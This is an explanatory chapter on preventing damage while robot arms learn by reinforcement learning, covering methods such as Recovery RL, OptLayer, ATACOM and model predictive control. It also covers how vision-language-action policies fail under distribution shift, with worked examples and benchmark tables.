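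## How can damage be prevented during learning?

A designer can discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty from the reward, as Abbas and colleagues did with their UR5 arm. The penalty works as a price, and an algorithm that maximises total reward will accept a collision whenever the gain is worth more than the price. Suppose success is worth 1 and each collision costs $c$. A reckless policy succeeds in 95% of episodes and collides in 5%, while a careful one succeeds in 80% and never collides. The reckless policy earns more on average if

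$$0.95 - 0.05c > 0.80, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c < 3.$$

With a penalty of 2, training therefore favours an arm that hits something every 20 episodes.

Raising the damage penalty $c$ discourages exploration at the start of training. In the invented cube example, an untrained arm succeeds once in 100,000 episodes and damages something once in 2,000. An episode of random motion then earns $0.00001 - 0.0005c$ on average, while an arm that never moves earns 0. Moving earns more than staying still only if $c$ is below 0.02, but the careful policy comes out ahead at the end of training only if $c$ is above 3, so no fixed penalty meets both conditions. By the first success, the arm will also have received about 50 penalties, so the critic will have learned almost nothing except which places to avoid, and many of those are close to the cube and the table.

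*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) tested four penalties on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. The reward was dense, decreasing with distance from the target and including a bonus near it. A collision ended the episode.

| Penalty per collision | Behaviour after 15,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 20 | Rushed to the target and never learned to avoid the obstacle |
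| 100 | Similar reward to a penalty of 200, but twice the collisions |
| 200 | Half the collisions of a penalty of 100 |
| 1,000 | Fewer collisions, but the arm stayed near its starting pose |

A workable collision penalty existed here, although the arm still had to collide many times to learn from it. Such a penalty should be harder to find with a sparse reward, because early in training there is no reward for progress to offset the penalties.

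### A limit instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process keeps damage out of the reward and gives it a separate limit. Each step has a reward and also a cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of an episode under policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

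The designer now chooses $d$, an acceptable collision rate, which is easier to justify than a price. The usual solution introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier again sets the penalty for collisions, but the algorithm adjusts it during training. It rises while the arm's collision rate is above the limit and falls while the rate is below it, and $\eta$ sets how fast it changes.

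The earlier example of the reckless and careful policies can be extended with a limit of one collision per 100 episodes. $\lambda$ starts at 0 and is updated after every 100 episodes, with $\eta = 10$. The reckless policy raises $\lambda$ by $10 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 0.4$ per update, so $\lambda$ passes 3 after eight updates. By then the arm has had about 40 collisions in 800 episodes, while the limit allows 8. The careful policy then takes over, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 3 and the reckless policy returns. In the long run, the arm uses the reckless policy in one batch out of five, which averages exactly one collision per 100 episodes. A neural network would change more gradually, but training would still push it to use the whole collision allowance.

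Even a policy that met this limit from the first episode could have 200 collisions in 20,000 episodes. The untrained arm in the cube example has about 50 collisions before its first success, far below the 1,000 allowed, so $\lambda$ stays at zero and the constraint has no effect, though it also doesn't discourage the arm from moving. A limit of one collision per 10,000 episodes would take effect, but with no successes to offset the collision penalty, $\lambda$ would keep rising until the arm had almost stopped moving.

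A limit on average cost can also allow severe damage. If the cost is an episode's peak force and the limit is 10 N, then 99 episodes at 9 N and one at 100 N satisfy the limit, because they average 9.9 N. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) list variants that instead limit the risk of bad outcomes or the probability of a violation, but note that these methods also often break their limits during learning.

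### Recovery RL and its safety critic

Software can also check each action before the arm carries it out. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, do this with a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation instead of the future reward:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = C_t + (1 - C_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

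where $C_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ sets how early the warning comes. If a collision is certain in five steps, the estimate is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ with a discount of 0.8 but only 0.03 with a discount of 0.5. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the lower discount gives no warning until one step before the collision. A very high discount has the opposite fault, because the critic then flags so much of the workspace that it can hardly tell safe states from unsafe ones.

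Recovery RL uses two policies: a task policy trained only to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained to reduce estimated risk. If the safety critic scores the task policy's proposed action above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The software then stores the result with the proposed action rather than the one the arm took. Without this relabelling, the task policy can't learn what its dangerous proposals lead to and may keep making them. In an experiment without relabelling, the arm rarely succeeded.

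Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unconstrained learning and five other safety methods, including a plain reward penalty and several that use a Lagrange multiplier. In the main manipulation test, a simulated arm had to lift a red block from among others without toppling any. Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations on this task, but only when its recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics. It did much worse with a simpler recovery network. In a version with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best competing method.

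Recovery RL was also tested on a da Vinci research robot, a cable-driven surgical arm with delicate parts. Using an overhead camera, the arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. The main results are ratios, calculated as the number of successes plus one divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the real arm, with three runs per method.

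A ratio of successes to collisions is a poor guide to repair costs because it doesn't reflect the total number of collisions. A run with 1,000 successes and 100 collisions scores 9.9, close to the 9.2 for a run with 100 successes and 10 collisions, despite having ten times as many collisions.

The safety critic also needs examples of violations before training starts. For the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues guided the gripper towards the red block and added noise once it was close, to make it likely to knock blocks over. They collected 20,000 transitions this way, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Some of the damage still happens, but earlier and under human control. This is fine if the robot only topples blocks, but less acceptable if it cracks connectors.

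In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic's warning could instead signal a person to take over, which would make human interventions more targeted.

### Learning about damage in simulation

Simulation can provide examples of safety violations without breaking anything. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) trained a set of safety critics in simulation, one for each kind of failure: collisions of the arm and the base, joint-limit violations, excessive force at the wrist, a slipping grasp and dropped objects. The critics use 3D point clouds instead of colour images because point clouds differ less between simulation and reality.

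A real wheeled robot, the Tiago++, starts with a video of a person doing a household task, such as putting something in a fridge. It samples movements close to the person's, carries out those with the lowest estimated risk, and uses a vision-language model to check whether that stage of the task is complete. This check provides a sparse reward for the search, although the robot does not train a policy by trial and error. A human observer flagged the unsafe actions over seven tasks.

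| What the robot did | Unsafe actions without critics | Unsafe actions with critics |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the person's motion | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| Explored around the person's motion | 14.2% | 0.6% |

The share of unsafe actions fell from 14.2% to 0.6%, a relative reduction of about 96%. The paper describes this as a 13.6% reduction in violations, but 13.6 is the difference in percentage points. At the remaining rate, 50 actions have a 26% chance of including at least one unsafe action, if the actions are independent.

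In five attempts per task, the robot that explored with critics succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, while the robot that copied the person directly never completed a whole task. In some stages, however, the copying robot got further, because the critics had rejected movements that would have worked.

These critics seem to transfer better than a policy would. Bahety and colleagues also trained imitation policies on the same simulated data, and 9.5% to 10.8% of those policies' actions on the real robot were unsafe. Learning that pushing a drawer sideways will overload the wrist is plausibly easier than learning how to open the drawer. But the critics only cover the listed failures, so a robot could scratch a worktop without triggering them, and they only cover scenes similar to the simulated ones.

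### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

If the limits are known as equations, software can correct an unsafe action directly. Pham and colleagues place a small optimisation problem between the policy and the robot. It takes the policy's proposed action $\tilde a$ and finds the closest action that satisfies all the limits:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G\,a \le h.$$

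The matrix $G$ and vector $h$ contain the limits for the current state. For joint speed this is simple. If the policy asks for a step of 0.3 radians and the limit is 0.2, the robot moves 0.2. For collisions, the rule limits how fast the distance $d$ to an obstacle may shrink:

$$\dot d \;\ge\; -\xi\,\frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m}.$$

The rule applies once $d$ is below $d_M$. Suppose $d_M$ is 10 cm, the safety margin $d_m$ is 2 cm and $\xi$ is 0.4 m/s. At 6 cm from the obstacle, the arm may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At 2 cm it may not approach at all, and if it is any closer, it has to back away.

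Pham and colleagues tested this on a simulated UR5 arm that reached for targets past an obstacle, again with a dense reward. They also varied which actions the network learned from.

| Training over 7,000 episodes | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5,350 | Avoidance not learned |
| Corrected; network learns from its proposals | 4,950 | None |
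| Corrected; network learns from the corrected actions | Never | None |
| Corrected; network learns from both, with a penalty for unsafe proposals | 3,250 | None |

The third row agrees with the relabelling result from Recovery RL. In both studies, a network made little progress when it learned only from the safety mechanism's actions and not from the actions the network itself had proposed. Correction also sped up learning in the best variant, partly because collisions no longer ended episodes early.

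A real arm then trained from scratch for six hours on a simpler version of the task, with a fixed target and a cake as the fixed obstacle, and never hit the cake. This is good evidence that the correction works when its inputs are accurate. The team had to supply 36 joint limits, 20 distances to monitor and a simplified shape for every part of the arm. In the tests with movable obstacles, a camera also tracked the obstacles' positions from printed markers. If the camera places an obstacle 5 cm from its true position, the software will keep the arm away from the wrong place, and the arm could hit the obstacle.

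### Changing what an action means

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", redefines the actions so that every output of the policy corresponds to a permitted motion. Write a limit as $k(s) \le 0$ and add a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures how much room is left:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The robot respects the limit as long as it moves along this surface. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, compares this to a point on a sphere, which stays there if its velocity is always tangent to the sphere.

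As a simplified example, let $z$ be the height of a fingertip that must not go below the table top at $z = 0$. Then $k = -z$, and the slack is the remaining gap, $\mu = z$. Suppose the controller scales the fingertip's velocity by the gap, so that $\dot z = z\,u$, where $u$ is the policy's action. The action $u = -1$ lowers the fingertip at 10 cm/s when it is 10 cm above the table, but at 1 cm/s when it is 1 cm above. Even if the policy chooses $u$ at random, the fingertip will slow down as it nears the table instead of hitting it.

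A computer sends commands in separate steps, and each straight step moves the robot slightly off a curved surface. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back, which keeps violations small but does not eliminate them. According to Robohub, violations were low in two simulated air hockey tasks, one with a planar robot and one with a Kuka arm that had to keep its tip on the table's surface. Liu and colleagues later proved that limited disturbances cause only limited violations. They also fine-tuned a policy on a real air hockey robot, whereas earlier work with ATACOM had only run finished policies on hardware.

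ATACOM needs a model of how the robot responds to commands and a differentiable formula for each limit. For obstacles with complicated shapes, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses neural networks to estimate the distance to the nearest surface. This makes the formula easier to obtain, but safety then depends on another learned estimate. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes ATACOM as relying on known dynamics and constraints.

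ATACOM also protects only one step at a time. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids every predator at each moment but ends up surrounded. An arm between two moving objects could get trapped in the same way, without any single action causing it.

### Planning a short way ahead

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one and then plans again. *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (Bing, Mavrichev and colleagues, 2023) combines MPC with a planner trained on a sparse reward. The planner learns with a method that is related to hindsight experience replay and picks intermediate goals between what the arm can already do and what it should do. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, with a larger penalty for a collision.

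When the robot runs, the planner proposes a nearby subgoal, and the controller looks for a path there that avoids the obstacles. If the controller finds no valid path, it continues with its previous plan, and if that runs out, it slows the arm down. The controller plans eight steps ahead, which is 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second. The fastest obstacles in the tests move 36 cm in that time.

In four simulated tasks, an arm had to move an object past obstacles, at least one of which was moving. With no collisions allowed, the combined system succeeded in all 100 episodes of each task. The planner alone succeeded about 75% of the time on one of the tasks. On a real Panda arm, the combined system succeeded in all three trials of each of the four tasks.

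These results are weaker than the word "guaranteed" in the title suggests. A run of 100 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and 12 real-world successes with a rate above 20%. The controller treats the gripper and object as a single moving box, so nothing in the model prevents the elbow from hitting something. It also includes a variable that allows it to violate an obstacle constraint in exchange for a penalty. Bing and colleagues trained the planner in simulation before they attached the controller, so the controller protected the finished system but not the learning process. Attaching it earlier should be possible, but the planner would then have to learn from movements that differ from its proposals, a problem that required special care in Recovery RL and OptLayer.

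### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to satisfy the constraint in every episode, from the first one on, while the robot's dynamics are still partly unknown. If $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$ and $f^*$ the true dynamics, the requirement is

$$J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \quad \text{for every } n.$$

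The algorithm keeps a set of randomly drawn models that all fit the data so far. A new policy has to stay within a somewhat stricter limit in every model. At first the models' predictions differ, so only cautious policies meet the limit in all of them. As data comes in, the predictions become more alike and bolder policies meet it too. If the robot would learn too little from the most rewarding policy, another constraint sends it to places where the models' predictions are still uncertain.

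The guarantee depends on at least one model being close to the truth. If each random model has a probability $p$ of being close enough, the number needed for a confidence of $1 - \delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - p)}.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, this gives 299 models. Vignola and colleagues say far fewer are enough in practice, although the formal guarantee doesn't cover that case.

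They also assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. They argue that nobody can certify any policy as safe without this prior knowledge. For a robot arm, a slow policy cloned from demonstrations might serve as the starting point, but the team would need separate evidence that it is safe. If the limit is one collision per 100 episodes, they would need 299 trials without a collision to be 95% confident that the policy meets it. Because the requirement limits expected cost, it still permits occasional collisions.

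### Force, speed and resets on a real arm

Much of the protection in real-robot experiments comes from simpler measures in the low-level controller, which carries out the policy's actions. With a compliant, spring-like controller, the force at rest is the stiffness times the distance between the gripper and its target position. If the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and software keeps the target within 1 cm of the gripper, a stationary arm presses with at most about 10 N, whatever the policy outputs.

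Moving the arm slowly also reduces the energy of a collision. If 5 kg of the arm takes part, the energy is 0.025 joules at 0.1 m/s and 0.625 joules, or 25 times as much, at 0.5 m/s. If an emergency stop takes 50 milliseconds, the arm travels 5 mm further at the slower speed and 25 mm at the faster one. But moving 40 cm takes 4 seconds at the slower speed instead of 0.8, so training on the robot takes longer. A workspace limit keeps the gripper inside a box, away from cameras and people, but doesn't control how hard it hits things inside the box.

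Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, combine several of these measures with a sparse reward and hindsight experience replay. A UR5e arm has to push a wooden block to within 4 cm of a target. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 otherwise, with 0.2 subtracted when the measured force exceeds 50 N and 0.2 added when the fingertips touch the block. The measured force also changes the action directly:

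$$a_t = \pi(s_t, g) + k\,F_t + \text{noise},$$

where $F_t$ is the force reading and $k$ sets how strongly the arm reacts. If the table pushes up on the gripper, this term moves the gripper up. Software also limits the speed to 0.1 m/s and stops the arm if the load on a joint is too high.

Without force and touch sensing, the simulated arm learned to knock or tumble the block towards the target. With both kinds of sensing, it learned faster and succeeded more often. Lin and colleagues then moved the policies to the real arm and counted any episode with a collision as a failure. Force sensing and the safety measures raised the success rate there too, but it stayed far below the rate in simulation. Each version had only ten real trials.

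The force penalty is small. A hard push that lasts one step lowers the reward by 0.2, while finishing one step sooner raises it by 1, so such a push still increases the total reward if it saves any time. The direct reaction to force and the speed limit probably matter more for safety on the real arm, because they do not depend on what the policy has learned.

Damage can also occur during resets, since the arm moves thousands of times between episodes with no policy in control. Pham and colleagues found that moving straight back to the starting pose could cause collisions, so their arm replays its path in reverse, which works as long as nothing has moved into the path. SafeMimic's robot similarly undoes its last movement when every option looks unsafe, which can also close a drawer it has just opened. After 50 such movements without success, it goes back to the last grasp and tries another.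 But reversing the arm's movements does not pick up a dropped bottle, so a person still has to tidy up after some episodes.

### When the task requires contact

Distance limits suit tasks in which the arm should touch nothing, and most of the experiments with strict filters used such tasks. To stack a cube, however, the gripper has to touch it, and OptLayer's distance rule would stop the gripper 2 cm short in the earlier example. A designer can exempt the gripper and the cube from the rule, but then nothing prevents the gripper from crushing the cube or slamming it down.

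A limit on force would make more sense, but a filter that corrects actions before the arm moves has to predict the force. Against a stiff metal part, a position error of 1 mm might change the force by 50 N, so a safety margin wide enough to prevent a damaging push would also block a tight insertion. With the compliant controller described above, the same error changes the force by only about 1 N. This helps explain why Luo and colleagues relied on a compliant low-level controller for their insertion tasks.

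A safety critic can learn to predict excessive force without an exact model of contact, but it needs examples of excessive force to learn from. It will also make mistakes, which the task policy may learn to exploit. If a shortcut to the reward leads through a region that the critic wrongly rates as safe, training pushes the arm towards that region, much as it pushes a policy towards the errors of a learned reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep updating their critic during training, which can correct such a mistake, but only after the arm has collided.

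A force limit can also be too low for the task. The snap-fit buckle in the tests by Noseworthy and colleagues needed 15 N, so an arm that can press with only 10 N will never close it. Under a sparse reward, this failure looks the same as poor exploration, because the reward is −1 at every step of every episode in both cases. A team can tell them apart by having a person steer the arm through the task under the same limits. Demonstrations recorded under those limits already provide this check.

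## How do trained policies fail under new conditions?

Teams usually test a policy in conditions much like those it was trained in. Once the policy is in use, someone may move the camera, sunlight may reach the table, or a supplier may deliver smoother cubes. A difference like this between training and use is called a distribution shift. The mismatch between simulation and reality is one example, but a policy trained entirely on real hardware can face many others.

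| Change to the cube task | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Someone moves the camera | The cube appears elsewhere in the image, and the gripper closes beside it |
| The light changes | A red cube looks brown, and the policy no longer responds to it |
| The cube starts somewhere else | The arm needs a motion that it never made in training |
| A cylinder replaces the cube | A grip that suits flat sides slips off |
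| The cube is more slippery | The image looks the same, but the usual grip fails |
| Other objects lie nearby | The arm picks up the wrong one |
| The instruction has new wording | The text input is unfamiliar, although the task is the same |

If the camera, the lighting or the wording of the instruction changes, the old motion would still stack the cube, but the policy may no longer produce it. A new starting position or shape requires a different motion. Lower friction is difficult to handle because the camera image doesn't show it. The policy can only respond once the cube begins to slip, so it needs some experience of slipping cubes.

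### Seven changes, one at a time

Most VLA developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and many policies succeed in over 95% of its episodes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from differences in object position too small to see.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published policies, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the policies. RIPT-VLA had additional training by reinforcement learning, while the other four learned by imitation.

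| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Same, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 97.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 58.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 36.7 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 80.1 |
| Light | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 87.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 90.4 |
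| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 76.5 |

Some of the camera changes that the paper calls modest are large, including doubling the distance to the scene and swinging the camera around it by 15 to 75 degrees. The table therefore doesn't show that bumping the camera slightly would make a policy fail. The results for the starting pose are more worrying. Every policy in the table lost more than half of its successes when the starting joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (6 to 29 degrees).

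A wrist camera helped considerably when the main camera moved or the light changed, because it moves with the gripper and captures objects from close up. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. When both cameras were blacked out, success rates fell to nearly zero.

Changes can also make each other worse. A new viewpoint alone leaves OpenVLA-OFT with 61% of its usual successes, and a new starting pose leaves it with 38%. If the two effects were independent, the success rate under both would be

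$$\frac{59.7 \times 37.2}{97.1} \approx 22.9\%.$$

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes over 2,000 trials and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the changes had independent effects. A team that tests each change separately will therefore overestimate how well the policy performs at a new site where several changes occur at once.

Newer policies do much better on this benchmark. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026), which also learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 98.2% of the original episodes and 87.8% of the changed ones. It still succeeded in 96.2% of episodes with a new starting pose, so imitation does not inevitably cause the collapse seen in 2025. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent policy's success rate dropped from 96.75% to 80.03%, which means that failures rose from about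 one attempt in 31 to one in 5.

Training on more varied data helps policies handle some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful episodes that included changes such as new camera views and starting poses. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The test used the same kinds of change as the new training data, so the gains may not extend to changes missing from that data, such as different friction.

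### When the policy learns the wrong cue

If the cube always starts within a few centimetres of the same place during training, a policy that moves to the cube and a policy that moves to that place will produce nearly the same actions. Both get the same error in imitation training and the same return from a sparse reward, so training does not favour the policy that moves to the cube. The difference appears only when the cube starts somewhere else.

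Zhou and colleagues found several signs of such shortcuts in VLAs that score above 90% on LIBERO. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, a policy told to put the dressing in the basket reached for the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper on empty space. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. These are single examples, not measured rates, but the experiment with displaced objects supports them. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and that of the newer π0.5 did so at roughly 0.4. If the units are metres, as is usual in simulators, 0.2 units is 20 cm, a small displacement for a person tidying a table.

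Fei and colleagues separated two changes that the table groups under "object layout". Adding unfamiliar objects only slightly reduced several policies' success, but moving the target reduced success sharply. The policies had apparently learned to ignore clutter but not to find the target in a new place.

The good results with new wording are misleading for a similar reason. If the camera image alone shows which task the robot should do, the policy can succeed without using the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of LIBERO tasks, and only its results on long tasks fell substantially. Fei and colleagues then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero because the arm usually carried out the old task. The demonstrations had never required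 the policy to use the instruction, unlike in the drawer experiments, where the reward model taught a policy to favour the wrong object.

### Value estimates away from the data

Reinforcement learning adds a source of error that plain imitation doesn't have, because the critic has to extrapolate to states and actions that aren't in the replay buffer. For example, suppose the value of a state is −10 when the gripper is 10 cm to the left of the cube, −5 at 5 cm and 0 at the cube. A network that extrapolates linearly will predict a value of +5 when the gripper is 5 cm to the right of the cube. No return can be above 0 when every reward is −1 or 0, but an ordinary network's output isn't capped at 0.

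An algorithm that picks the highest-scoring action also tends to pick overestimates. Take two actions whose true value is −10, and let each estimate be 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. At least one of them is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages

$$0.75 \times (-8) + 0.25 \times (-12) = -9,$$

although neither action is worth more than −10. The Bellman target then passes the error on to earlier states. New experience can correct the estimate during training, but not afterwards.

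How much a critic's errors matter after training depends on the method. Many trained policies run without their critic, so its errors affect them only through how it shaped the actor during training. Methods such as IBRL, however, use the critic at every step to choose between two proposed actions, so a misleading score in an unfamiliar scene can directly change the robot's next movement.

### Small errors and long tasks

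The robot can also cause distribution shift itself, because a cloned policy's small mistakes lead the robot into situations unlike those in the training data.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell on how fast such errors can build up. (This is not the team that worked on constraint manifolds.) Suppose a policy makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each familiar step, and that after one error it never recovers, so every remaining step goes wrong too. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most about

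$$\epsilon T + \epsilon (T-1) + \dots + \epsilon \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.002$, this gives 2.5 bad steps in an episode of 50 steps and 10 in an episode of 100, so doubling the length quadruples the number of bad steps. If the policy could correct each error immediately, there would be only 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps, so the ability to recover matters more as tasks get longer.

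Many current policies do not adjust when a step fails. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot passes a key from one hand to the other and inserts it. After a failed handover, many policies still attempted the insertion.

Stages of a task multiply in much the same way as steps. If each of five stages succeeds 98% of the time once the previous one is complete, the whole task succeeds in

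$$0.98^5 \approx 90.4\%$$

of attempts. A shift that lowers each stage to 90% reduces the whole task to 59%. To reach 99% overall, each stage would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that each stage starts from the conditions in which its rate was measured. In the HIL-SERL shelf assembly experiments, the cloned policies did far worse in sequence than their separate success rates predicted. Zhou and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

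### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. They started with the same vision-language-action model, OpenVLA, and trained two policies to put an object on a plate with a simulated arm. The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that computes paths from exact positions. The other policy was trained on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns only from the current policy's own episodes. The reward was nearly sparse, with 1 for placing the object and 0.1 for grasping and holding it.

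The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds, followed by the share of its original success rate that each policy kept.

| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Kept, imitation | Kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong image disturbance | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
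| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New wording | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning has the higher success rate in every row, but it was already 15.7 points ahead under training conditions. The shares in the last two columns adjust for that lead. By that measure, reinforcement learning has no consistent advantage when only the scene's appearance changes, but a very large one when the arm starts in a new pose or the object moves. In the recorded episodes, the imitation policy continued its motion after a missed grasp, while the reinforcement learning policy went back and tried again.

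Practice exposes the robot to its own mistakes, which probably explains much of the gap. The motion planner's demonstrations follow a narrow range of efficient paths and contain no missed grasps. Increasing their number to 64,000 brought no clear improvement, perhaps because the extra demonstrations covered the same situations. Human demonstrations, especially ones that include corrections, might have narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they tested only one type of task, and only in simulation.

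Other comparisons show smaller benefits. In the earlier table, RIPT-VLA is within three points of OpenVLA-OFT under every change and no better with a new starting pose, possibly because a policy that already succeeds 97% of the time in a narrow set of scenes gets little practice at recovering. When *RobustVLA* (2025) added noise to RIPT-VLA's actions, the success rate fell from 84.7% at the lowest noise level to 48.1% at twice that level and 18.8% at three times. *VLA-RFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added over six points when the goal changed or several changes were combined, but less when the robot's starting state changed.

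An average gain can also hide new failures. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner that directs a frozen VLA, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage raised success on the 10,030 cases of LIBERO-Plus from 66.7% to 72.2%. The planner then succeeded in 1,547 cases it had failed after imitation alone, but failed in 999 where it had succeeded. Each case was run only once, so some of these reversals are due to chance. The overall gain is well beyond chance, but a factory that switched to the newer planner could still find that it fails at a job the older one could do.

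Reinforcement learning seems to help most when training lets the robot get into trouble and recover. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) similarly summarizes the benefit as mainly better task understanding and execution. This gives no reason to expect a policy to handle a new camera position if the camera never moved during training.

### RoboDojo

RoboDojo, a much harder benchmark than LIBERO, has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks on real robots. Chen and colleagues trained 30 policies on demonstrations, using 100 demonstrations each for most tasks, so the results concern imitation learning.

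For 12 of the simulated tasks, half of the test episodes used the standard scene. The other half had different backgrounds, lighting and target objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter. The first two columns of figures show the score for each half, from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. The last two show the overall success rates.

| | Score, standard scene | Score, changed scene | Success, simulation | Success, real robots |
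|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 22.0 | 1.6 | 8.8% | – |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.3 | 7.0 | 8.0% | – |
| π0.5 | 20.9 | 5.8 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 17.9 | 3.0 | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Human operators | – | – | 76.0% | 100% |

The human results show that the tasks are feasible with the same robots, though the operators had over 1,000 hours of practice and had helped to record the demonstrations. The policies' low success rates are mostly due to the difficulty of the tasks and only partly to distribution shift, since no policy scored above 22 even in the standard scene. In the shifted scene, the leading policy scored 93% lower than in the standard scene, and Spatial Forcing, which has extra training in spatial perception, scored 67% lower.

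A model can score high on LIBERO and still fail almost completely on another set of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original LIBERO episodes, but its success rate on RoboDojo's simulated tasks was 0.02%, even after training on RoboDojo's demonstrations.

### How many trials are enough?

A success rate measured in a test is an estimate of the policy's true rate. If a policy succeeds in 63 of 70 episodes, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 96%. If the true rate were below 80%, the policy would succeed in 63 or more episodes less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 96%, the policy would succeed in 63 or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The width of the interval depends strongly on the number of trials.

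| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

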